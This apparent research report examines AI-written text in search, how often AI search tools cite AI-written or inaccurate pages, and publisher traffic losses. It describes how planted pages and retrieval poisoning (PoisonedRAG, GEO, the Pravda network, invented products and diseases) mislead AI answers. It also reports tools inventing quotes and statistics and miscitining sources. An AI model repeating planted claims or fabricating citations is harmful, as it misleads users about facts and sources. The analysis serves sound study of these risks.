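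Retrievers seem to learn a preference for AI text from their training examples. Passages that people had marked as relevant were more predictable than the rest of the collection, and their wording was slightly more specific. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to favor these features will also favor AI text, even if it answers the query no better. Predictability can explain only a small part of the preference, though, since the correlation between perplexity (which is lower for more predictable text) and the retrievers' scores was between −0.021 and −0.033.

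Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also found that the preference comes from training. Retrievers they trained on AI text developed a pronounced preference for it, so the bias could grow if developers train retrievers on a web with more AI text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which keyword-based rankers showed no such consistent preference.

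It is unclear how much of this applies to Google or Bing. Commercial engines combine text matching with links, location and many other signals, and the experiments control for the differences in age, subject and reputation that separate real pages. Both engines could have a small preference for AI wording that these other factors outweigh. The preference could matter more for an agent that searches a collection with a neural retriever alone. Even there, a faithful rewrite does not directly reduce accuracy, but it can push the original source down the list, where the agent may not look.

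### Is search getting worse?

No public index tracks the quality of search results, and the existing measurements can't be combined to show a trend. Graphite found an AI share of 12% on Google in May 2024 and 14% in June 2025, but it changed detectors in between. The two Bing studies used different numbers of searches and different versions of the detection method. Bevendorff and colleagues measured a decline in affiliate spam, but their measurements ended in 2023 and they didn't know whether the decline would last.

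Google's own statements can't replace the missing evidence. *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that a Google official said the company's changes under the Digital Markets Act caused the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history. Google has an obvious interest in saying this while it is in dispute with the regulator.

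Outsiders are also finding Google harder to observe. Its spam policies forbid automated searches for checking rankings without permission, and Bevendorff and colleagues used Startpage as a stand-in for Google. Schwartz (2026), in *Google November 2026 Core Update Ranking Volatility*, suspects that the November update drew less discussion because commercial tracking tools were struggling to follow Google's rankings. Those tools measure how much the results move, which is a poor measure of their quality even when tracked accurately.

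AI text has almost certainly become more common in search results since 2022, when there was very little of it anywhere. Whether the results have become less accurate is unknown. Finding out would require repeating the same searches for several years and having people check the facts on the pages returned, and none of these studies included such fact-checking.

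## How often do AI search tools cite AI-written or inaccurate pages?

About one in six pages cited by AI search tools appears to be AI-written. Nobody has counted how many of the cited pages are inaccurate. Studies that check the tools' answers find many errors, but most of the errors they can trace came from the tool misreading a good page or citing one that didn't contain the claim.

### AI text among the cited pages

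The one-in-six figure comes from *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), which tested ChatGPT with web search switched on, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity on 712 English questions. The 257 health questions and 175 political questions came from users of AI search tools in 2025, and the 280 environmental questions from users of a climate chatbot in 2023. A program entered the questions through each tool's public website, so the answers should match what ordinary users see.

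The tools cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. The rest included PDFs, videos and pages that had disappeared. The detector Pangram rated 3,056 (16%) of the readable pages as likely or highly likely to be AI text.

| Tool | Different pages cited per question | Pages cited in total | Flagged as AI text | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 6,007 | 1,614 | 26.9% |
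| Gemini | 7.3 | 5,168 | 782 | 15.1% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 5,636 | 472 | 8.4% |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 10,453 | 765 | 7.3% |

The last column shows flagged pages as a share of all the pages each tool cited. For three tools, this share differs slightly from the paper's percentages (27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini and 9.4% for Perplexity), which don't match its page counts. All these shares are too low because the totals include pages that were never run through the detector. If every tool's pages were equally easy to extract, Copilot's share would be about 37% and ChatGPT's about 10%.

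The same calculation gives a share of 16.3% for health questions, 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. The environment had the most flagged pages but not the highest share, although the paper's text names it as the worst topic.

Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 3.6% of all citations. PubMed Central (a US government archive of medical research papers), the publisher ScienceDirect, Reddit and the US Environmental Protection Agency came next. Pangram flagged only 1.3% of the Wikipedia pages and 4% of those from PubMed Central, but 12% of the Reddit pages and 35 of 78 pages from the *Times of India*. Most of the AI text was on little-known sites. Pangram flagged at least one page on 1,754 sites, and exactly one page on two-thirds of them.

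Pangram flagged all 62 cited pages from iere.org, an environmental site, as AI-written. It also flagged all 99 from five sections of sustainability-directory.com and all 28 from factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and says that "Accuracy is hard." Copilot cited such sites the most. Its most common source of flagged pages was iere.org on the environment, biologyinsights.com on health and factually.co on politics, while Perplexity's was Reddit on all three topics.

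The 16% figure is probably an underestimate. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts that the researchers generated, but it missed 33 of 105 recent articles from seven news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it misses AI text at that rate everywhere and never flags human text, the true share is 16 / 0.686, or about 23%. But nobody confirmed that a model wrote all 105 articles, so this correction may be too large.

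Even 23% is within the 17 to 33% range for English web pages with a reasonable amount of prose. As with ordinary search results, the tools could be avoiding some AI text or just citing many old pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the pages were accurate.

### How many answers cite at least one AI page?

If an answer cites five pages, and each has an independent 16% chance of being AI text, the chance that at least one is AI text is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. Answers in this audit cited about nine pages, which raises the chance to about 79%.

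The same calculation with each tool's own numbers gives 93% for Copilot, 70% for Gemini, 67% for ChatGPT and 50% for Perplexity. ChatGPT has the lowest share of AI-written pages among its citations, but it cites nearly twice as many pages as Perplexity, so more of its answers would include an AI-written page.

The real figures are probably lower, since AI pages are unlikely to be spread evenly over questions. If 32% of the pages used for half of all questions were AI-written, and none of the pages used for the other half were, only 43% of answers with five citations would include an AI page. If each answer cited either only AI pages or none, the figure would be 16%. The audit's 16% share of AI pages may also overstate their share of citations, because it counts each page once, while tools cite some pages repeatedly and the sites they cite most tend to have little AI text. AI text the audit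 missed would make the real figures higher. The audit doesn't report how many answers cited an AI page.

### Three ways for a cited answer to fail

AI search tools can repeat false claims from the pages they cite. Dataconomy describes a *Guardian* test in which ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, cited the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia for claims about the historian Sir Richard Evans that the newspaper had already debunked.

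A tool can also misreport an accurate page. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), an audit that the European Broadcasting Union ran with 22 public broadcasters, gives an example. Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited presented the tariffs as punishment for their failure to act against fentanyl trafficking.

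Finally, the cited page may not contain the claim it is cited for. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, many figures in the answer appeared in neither of the two cited sources. The figures could have been right, but the journalist found it nearly impossible to check them.

An error in an AI search answer can clearly be attributed to the web only when the cited page is wrong, and some errors are hard to attribute to either the page or the tool. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. The article was presumably right when it was published, and it supports the claim, so a check that only compared the answer with its source would miss the error. Here the tool failed to account for the article's date, but if an old page showed no date, the error would be harder to blame on the tool.

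### Answers about the news

For the EBU and BBC audit, journalists in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to 30 common news questions, in 14 languages. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity generated the answers in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were significant in 31% of all answers, and accuracy problems in 20%.

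The tools had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18 to 22% of answers, but Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of 18% for the other three. In 42% of its answers, Gemini didn't link to any specific page. It often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links that included nothing from CBC. Every question asked the tool to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini met this request only by naming the broadcaster. The problem might be less common when people ask questions without that request.

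Neither score measures any of the three failures on its own. The sourcing score combines missing links, invented links and pages that don't support the claim. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside the audit lists many of these problems separately, but the audit doesn't give a rate for each. The accuracy score combines cases where the page was wrong or outdated with cases where the tool misreported the page. The audit reports that both occurred but doesn't count them separately.

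Misquotation is easier to attribute because the journalists compared the quotes with the cited source. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with the quotes. For example, Perplexity gave the BBC three quotes about a strike by Birmingham refuse workers. It had apparently invented two of them and reworded the third.

Problems were much more common with some types of question than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Pages about a disaster go out of date within hours, and the tools mixed articles from different days.

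The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over time. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be. The first round used paid versions of some tools and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress.

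The graders had a stake in the result because they were judging how AI companies treat their own journalism, and one participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI over copyright. The models tested are also old by now, since ChatGPT was running GPT-4o. The study does not seem to have been repeated by July 2026, when the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

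### Research agents in 2026

Newer evidence comes mostly from research agents, which write long reports with citations. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. In each system, a main model coordinates the work and assembles the report, while other models search, read pages and write notes. Facts and citations can be lost or altered each time one model passes text to another.

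The team checked whether the cited pages supported each sentence that needed a citation. When they didn't, the team traced the sentence back through the system, comparing it at each step with the model's input, until they found the model that introduced the error.

| System | Model that assembles the report | Claims that the cited pages support | Errors that went beyond what the model had received | Implied share of all claims |
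|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | A leading model | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | GPT-5 | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b, a small open model | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

The last column is the share of unsupported claims multiplied by the share of errors in the column before it. The result is approximate because one claim can contain several errors.

In most of the AI-Q and MS-Agent failures, the model had read something that supported the claim but attached an incomplete citation or none at all. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit's failures were worse, because it repeatedly attached precise, made-up statistics to sources that didn't contain them.

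These AI search tools misreport pages much less when they read one at a time. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had mistakes in 0.9% of the sentences checked, and TrajectoryKit's had them in 14.9%. When AI-Q summarised all the results of a search together, the rate was 62%.

A language model did the checking and agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences between systems mean little. Commercial agents may do better than these three.

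Scores for commercial agents look better, partly because they often measure something easier. In a larger test of AI-Q on 50 tasks, Hirsch and colleagues found that 87.6% of its citations were sound but only 64.5% of its claims had adequate support. Claims with no citation lower only the second figure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises a 2025 benchmark that scored only citations, with results from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a 2026 benchmark based on tasks from Perplexity's users, the best system reached 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two benchmarks used different tasks and scoring, so the lower figures don't mean agents got worse.

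AI models also miscite research papers. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers in three open-weight models' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. One AI judge rated 37.4% of the cited papers as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. A second AI judge rated 10.6% as not supporting it. The study detected no connection between citing the wrong paper and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded.

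### Wrong pages and Grokipedia

Measuring how often tools repeat inaccurate pages is much harder, because someone has to establish the truth independently of the source. The closest tests start from known falsehoods. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Well-known propaganda is probably easier to recognise than an ordinary mistake on an obscure page.

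AI tools can quickly start citing a new AI-written source, as they did with Grokipedia. By March 2026, five months after its launch, Ahrefs had counted 356,200 citations of it in AI answers (Law, 2026, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*). Wikipedia had 24.9 million, 70 times as many, but it received an estimated 1,615 times as many visits from search engines. Relative to those visits, AI tools cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Grokipedia's pages also ranked far lower in ordinary search, at position 41 on average compared with 12 for Wikipedia, so a low search ranking doesn't keep a source out of AI answers.

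Grokipedia's share of all citations was still tiny. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* gives an estimate by the marketing firm Profound of 0.01 to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Ahrefs had by then found Grokipedia in about 8,600 Gemini answers and 7,700 Copilot answers, but in only two from Perplexity.

Averages like these can hide a problem with obscure questions. In the *Guardian*'s test, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times across more than a dozen questions. It did not cite the site on subjects where the press had widely reported its errors, such as HIV/AIDS, but did on less familiar ones. The newspaper chose the questions, so the test can't give a general rate, but the pattern is consistent with data voids.

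Grokipedia can drop Wikipedia's references when it copies an article. PolitiFact found that its article on "Monday" was a 96% match for Wikipedia's but had none of the 22 references. A Cornell Tech analysis found that 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, went to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as poor, according to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. The analysis covered nearly all of Grokipedia as it stood in late October 2025, according to Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*, and the site has grown a lot since.

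### How much of the error comes from the web?

No audit has measured how many errors in AI answers come from web pages and how many come from the search tool. The EBU and BBC scores combine the two, and Hirsch and colleagues did not assess the accuracy of the retrieved pages. But when a citation doesn't support its claim, the error almost always comes from the tool, unless the page has changed since the tool retrieved it. Such citations are common in every audit that measures them.

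About 13% of AI-Q's claims went beyond anything the model had received. As a rough comparison, if all of those claims were false and 16% of an agent's claims came from AI pages, 80% of the claims from AI pages would have to be false to cause as many errors. That is far more than the evidence suggests. Even in the newspaper review, where 41% of the AI articles contained a hallucinated claim, most of the claims in those articles may well have been true. Some of AI-Q's unsupported claims must have been true, but if half were, 40% of the claims from AI pages would still have to be false.

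AI-written pages probably cause a small share of today's errors, and the search tools themselves cause most of them. The share caused by inaccurate web pages of any kind is less certain, because people also write wrong pages and leave outdated ones online. That share is probably largest for breaking news and obscure questions. None of these audits covers models released since August 2026, which may make fewer mistakes of their own.

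If AI search tools make fewer errors of their own, inaccurate web pages will cause a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose a tool adds errors to 13% of its claims and repeats errors from web pages in another 5%. The pages then cause 28% of the errors. If the tool's own rate falls to 3% and the pages stay the same, the total error rate falls from 18% to 8%, but the pages cause 63% of the errors.

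## How easily can planted pages mislead AI search tools?

A planted page is one that somebody publishes to influence search results or AI answers. A handful of them can change an AI answer when few other pages cover the question, as journalists and researchers have shown with invented products and diseases. Planted pages seem to be much less effective when there are many good pages on the subject.

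### Why a few pages can be enough

An AI search tool bases its answer on the few pages it retrieves for a query. A planted page can therefore mislead the tool if the tool retrieves it and accepts its claims, even though the web has billions of pages on other subjects.

Take the simple agent from earlier, which reads three pages and goes with the majority. Suppose it picks them at random from all the pages that address the question, that every honest page is right, and that every planted page makes the same false claim. The chance of a false answer is then:

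| Honest pages on the question | With 3 planted pages | With 10 planted pages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 10.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 95.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Real search engines rank pages instead of drawing them at random. Ranking could favor genuine pages, which may be on better-known sites, or planted pages, which may match the question's wording more closely.

The bottom two rows are data voids. The right-hand column shows how repeating a claim across many sites can affect an agent, at least one that counts ten copies as ten sources. Language models have made such repetition easy, but people can also write planted pages themselves, and most AI text is produced for other purposes.

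Companies also publish "best of" lists that put themselves first. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that one such article, even on the company's own website, was enough for Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) to repeat the claim. Lily Ray, a search marketing specialist, called the tactic "remarkably simple". It may work partly because nobody publishes pages disputing these rankings, so a search finds nothing to contradict them.

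### Invented products and diseases

In March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed on its annual consumer rights show how fake articles can mislead AI models. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes how an industry insider made up a fitness wristband with impossible specifications and used software to generate more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked it highly. The software was openly on sale, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), and the planted material included reviews by customers and experts who didn't exist.

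Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, or GEO. It can be harmless, as when it makes accurate pages easier for AI tools to find and cite. But the investigation found that companies were already mass-producing promotional articles to manipulate AI answers (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*).

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain misled ChatGPT and Google's AI answers with a single page. He wrote on his own website that he was the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs, and within a day both were repeating the claim. In May 2026, Google changed the opening of its spam policies to list "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" as a form of spam, though the new wording doesn't by itself help Google detect such attempts. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (2026) reports that Google wanted to make clear that the policies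 cover all of its search products. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* links the change to the BBC's investigation, but also reports Google's position that it only clarifies rules the company already enforced.

An invented eye condition, "bixonimania", spread further. Within weeks of the researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström uploading fake papers about it, major AI systems were describing it as real. The papers contained obvious clues that they were fake. Mind Matters lists some of them, including an author at a non-existent university, thanks to a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", and a plain statement that the whole paper was made up. Three researchers in India nevertheless cited the papers as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their article, according to the nursing site Nurse.org (*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*). Until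 the retraction, an agent looking for a second source would have found one in a peer-reviewed journal.

All of these tests used subjects that were invented or that nobody else had written about, so they belong in the bottom row of the table. They show that planting can work quickly, but not how often it works on questions people actually ask. Failed attempts are also less likely to make the news.

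### The dispute over the Pravda network

The most debated case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The Daily Declaration (2025) cites an estimate that it publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year, in at least 46 languages. NewsGuard believes the network's real target is chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with a claim so that it ends up in models' training data or search results.

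In March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. According to the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, refuted them in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%. A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
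|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten, including smaller ones such as Pi and Le Chat | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok |
| Questions | 15 false claims from the network | 13 prompts: 5 from NewsGuard, 5 on very specific Pravda stories, 3 on widely debunked claims |
| Answers | Probably 450, judging by the percentages | 416 |
| What counts as a failure | Repeating the claim, possibly with a warning attached | Confirming the claim |
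| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |

The easier prompts in the second study can't explain the whole gap. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so NewsGuard's five prompts produced 160. Only 21 answers in the study supported a false claim. Even if all 21 came from NewsGuard's prompts, the failure rate for those prompts would be 13%, well under half of NewsGuard's figure.

The choice of chatbots probably explains some of the remaining difference. But NewsGuard also tested the four brands that the second study covered. If those four failed at most 13% of the time in NewsGuard's test too, the other six must have failed about 47% of the time, which is possible but high.

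Scoring may matter as much. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's headline figure for an earlier audit, 31.75%, did include answers that carried a disclaimer (Sadeghi, 2024, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*). Since NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its coding scheme, outsiders can't tell how much each of these differences contributed.

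The two sides also disagree about why chatbots cite the network. In the second study, 34 answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and only four of them used the link to support a false claim. Twenty of the 34 answers came from the prompts about very specific Pravda stories, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, and none came from the prompts about the three widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they encounter a data void. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

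The 416 answers are weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be, because the team put the same 13 prompts to each chatbot repeatedly and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer every time. The evidence also comes mostly from one chatbot, Copilot, which produced almost all the Pravda links.

However, other research has had similar results. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four assistants and collected 28,698 sources across all its topics. About 130 of the sources cited on Russia and Ukraine were disinformation sites, three-quarters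 of them tied to outlets such as News Pravda.

Data voids and deliberate planting can both explain false answers, and Riddle, a site that covers Russian politics, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it aims to. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does aim to, because it translates pro-Kremlin stories indiscriminately instead of concentrating on obscure ones. Their argument is reasonable, but a false answer misleads the person who gets it whatever Pravda's motive.

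New false claims can also create a void, because debunkings take time to appear. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". He hadn't, but six repeated the invented remark as fact, The Decoder reports. By then, chatbots could search the web and declined fewer questions than a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that both changes made them more useful but also exposed users to more falsehoods.

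### Tests in 2026

In its general audit for January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). The claims weren't specifically from the Pravda network, so the audit can't settle the earlier dispute.

The July 2026 test of foreign propaganda by NPR and NewsGuard, in which chatbots did better than search engines, is more useful here because NPR explained its scoring. Six chatbots each answered two questions about each of 15 false stories. One question was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true, such as "why did this happen?"

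An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers met all three conditions. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures, so it overstates how often the chatbots were simply fooled. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, but added in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

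The chatbots outperformed search engines even though NPR judged the engines leniently, counting a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Bing's AI summaries usually failed to debunk the stories. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones, which suggests that planted pages contributed to at least some of the failures.

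Google disagreed with the test's methodology and called the questions "rare". The questions are unusual, since few people ask why Ukraine bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Google also said that it had already updated some of the answers, and the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce a summary. These fixes help, but if they apply only to the reported queries, the tools could still repeat other planted stories.

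### Planted articles in real outlets

Most of the pages described so far appeared on sites that a careful agent might learn to distrust. Manipulators can avoid that distrust by getting a false or misleading article into a real publication. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which exposed an Iranian campaign built around seven invented journalists. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the campaign's operators placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran in roughly a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors.

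*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) gives the example of "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly a freelance writer, whose columns ran in a small Florida newspaper, on the American political site Daily Kos and in Middle East Monitor. Most of the outlets in the campaign were small or midsize, but one had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments, by contrast, drew few likes or replies.

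A Russian campaign described in the same report set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was these employees' original research. The operators separately used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of the claims in them spread widely enough that officials denied them. An AI-text detector would have missed much of the campaign's material because people wrote it.

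The International Burke Institute, another apparent Russian front, presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. Brandt found in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that its website listed at least three experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. Much of the academic work on the site appears to be copied and credited to the wrong people.

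Antoniuk reports no case of an AI search tool citing any of the Iranian or Russian material, so its effect on AI answers is unknown. But the usual advice, to prefer established outlets and look for several of them, would have favoured some of these articles. Reputable outlets can also mislead AI tools without a fake author being involved. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes a false claim that flooded search results and misled chatbots after reputable outlets repeated it.

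### Laboratory experiments

Researchers can measure the effect of planted text more precisely in a fixed collection. In the best-known experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false texts for each target question to collections of millions of passages. The models then gave the answer the researchers wanted about 90% of the time. The five texts for each question were less than 0.001% of a collection, which confirms that an attacker doesn't need to plant a large share of it.

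The conditions strongly favoured the attacker. The researchers knew the questions in advance and wrote each text to match one of them. The model normally received only five passages, so the planted ones could fill every place. Nothing filtered out spam or prioritised reputable sites, whereas a page on the live web has to get past a search engine first.

The 90% figure is therefore best read as the success rate once planted texts have taken over the search results. It doesn't measure how often that happens. The CCTV test suggests that planted texts can take over the results for an invented product within a few days. This is presumably much harder for a question that already has fifty good pages.

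Research on marketing has measured a milder effect. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2024), the paper that gave the practice its name, tested ways of rewriting web pages, such as adding quotations and statistics. The best rewrites increased a page's visibility in the AI answer by up to 40%. Visibility means how much of the answer draws on the page and how prominently, so a 40% gain doesn't mean that 40% of answers changed or that any became false. The experiment used only pages that a search had already retrieved, so it didn't measure how hard it is to get a page retrieved.

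An experiment could measure how quickly the risk falls as coverage improves by planting the same kind of false claim about subjects with two, ten and fifty genuine pages. Running it on the live web would mean publishing falsehoods that people might read, and the bixonimania papers show how hard such claims can be to take back.

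## Will the web keep its supply of original sources?

AI answers take visitors away from the sites that supply their facts, and many of the better news sites now tell AI crawlers to stay out. There is much less evidence on whether people are producing less original work as a result. The supply matters because an agent can look up a fact only if somebody has established it and put it on a page the agent can read.

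### Why lost visitors hurt original work most

For about two decades, search engines copied publishers' pages and sent them visitors in return. Some of those visitors saw ads, subscribed or donated. An AI answer draws on the same pages but often leaves the reader with no reason to visit them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that agents make the problem worse, because they read pages on a person's behalf without producing page views or ad income.

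A two-cent AI article can stay profitable after a loss of traffic that makes a $15 freelance article unprofitable, and original reporting often costs far more than either. At the same $5 in advertising per thousand visits, an investigation that cost $500 and attracts 120,000 visits makes a $100 profit. With 20% fewer visits, it loses $20. Subscriptions and donations soften the effect of lost traffic, but publishers also find most of their subscribers and donors among their visitors.

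### How many clicks do AI summaries take?

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,065 US adults, who used a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one group, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google as usual. When a search didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked equally often, so the extension itself probably didn't change people's behaviour.

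Google showed AI overviews on about 41% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to other websites an average of 0.37 times when they saw the overview and 0.62 times when the extension hid it, a reduction of about 40%. Showing the overview raised the share of searches that ended without a click to any website from 54% to 73%. These figures come from *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), a commentary on a later version of the paper. The paper's first draft reported a 38% drop in clicks. Links inside the overviews supplied only about 7% of the clicks on those searches.

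If searches with overviews would otherwise send websites as many visitors as searches without them, losing 40% of clicks on 41% of searches means losing about 16% of all clicks from Google. The true figure could differ because the participants were desktop users who take paid surveys, and two weeks is too short for people to form new habits.

Observational data also link AI overviews to fewer clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Pew Research Center published the same two percentages in 2025, so the two reports probably share their data and shouldn't count as separate evidence. The comparison also mixes different kinds of search. Google may show overviews mainly for simple questions, which would lead to fewer clicks anyway.

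Wikipedia seems to have lost a much smaller share. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the fact that Google made overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until 2025. They compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles. From the months before May 2024 to the months after, average monthly visits from search fell from 4,222 to 3,559 per English article, or 15.7%, and from 624 to 557 per German article, or 10.8%. If the English articles would otherwise have fallen by 10.8% too, the overviews account for the rest:

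1 − (1 − 0.157) / (1 − 0.108) = about 5.5%.

The same comparison with French gives 4.8%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a loss of about 15%, which appears to come from an earlier version of this study.

A 5% loss on Wikipedia and a 40% loss in the experiment can both be right, because the first is an average over all search visits and the second covers only searches with an overview. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If only US readers saw overviews, and overviews cut clicks by 40% on the searches where they appeared, Wikipedia would lose 5% if they appeared on about a third of the US searches that lead to it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also suggest other reasons for the difference, including that Wikipedia may lose less than ordinary publishers.

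Google disputes much of this. Its head of Search, Reid (2025), wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year. Google also rejects the Wikipedia study's measure of referrals, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Google's claim about total clicks could be true even if overviews reduce clicks per search, because people may be searching more or clicking on different sites. But Agarwal and Sen found that overviews didn't change how often people searched. They also tested the claim that clicks are of higher quality, and found no difference in how long visitors stayed on websites or how quickly they left. Google has the data to settle the dispute but, as Radsch points out, published none to support its claim.

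Individual sites can do better or worse than average. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of those features to see what it would lose. The features had supplied an estimated 21% of the site's clicks, three times the share that overview links supplied in the experiment, though its regular listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out.

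### Are people producing less?

Wikipedia's human page views in 2025 were about 8% below those of the same months in 2024, according to Wikimedia Foundation figures quoted by Pew Research Center. The foundation, which runs the site, blames generative AI and search summaries. It warned in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. However, fewer visitors don't necessarily mean fewer new pages.

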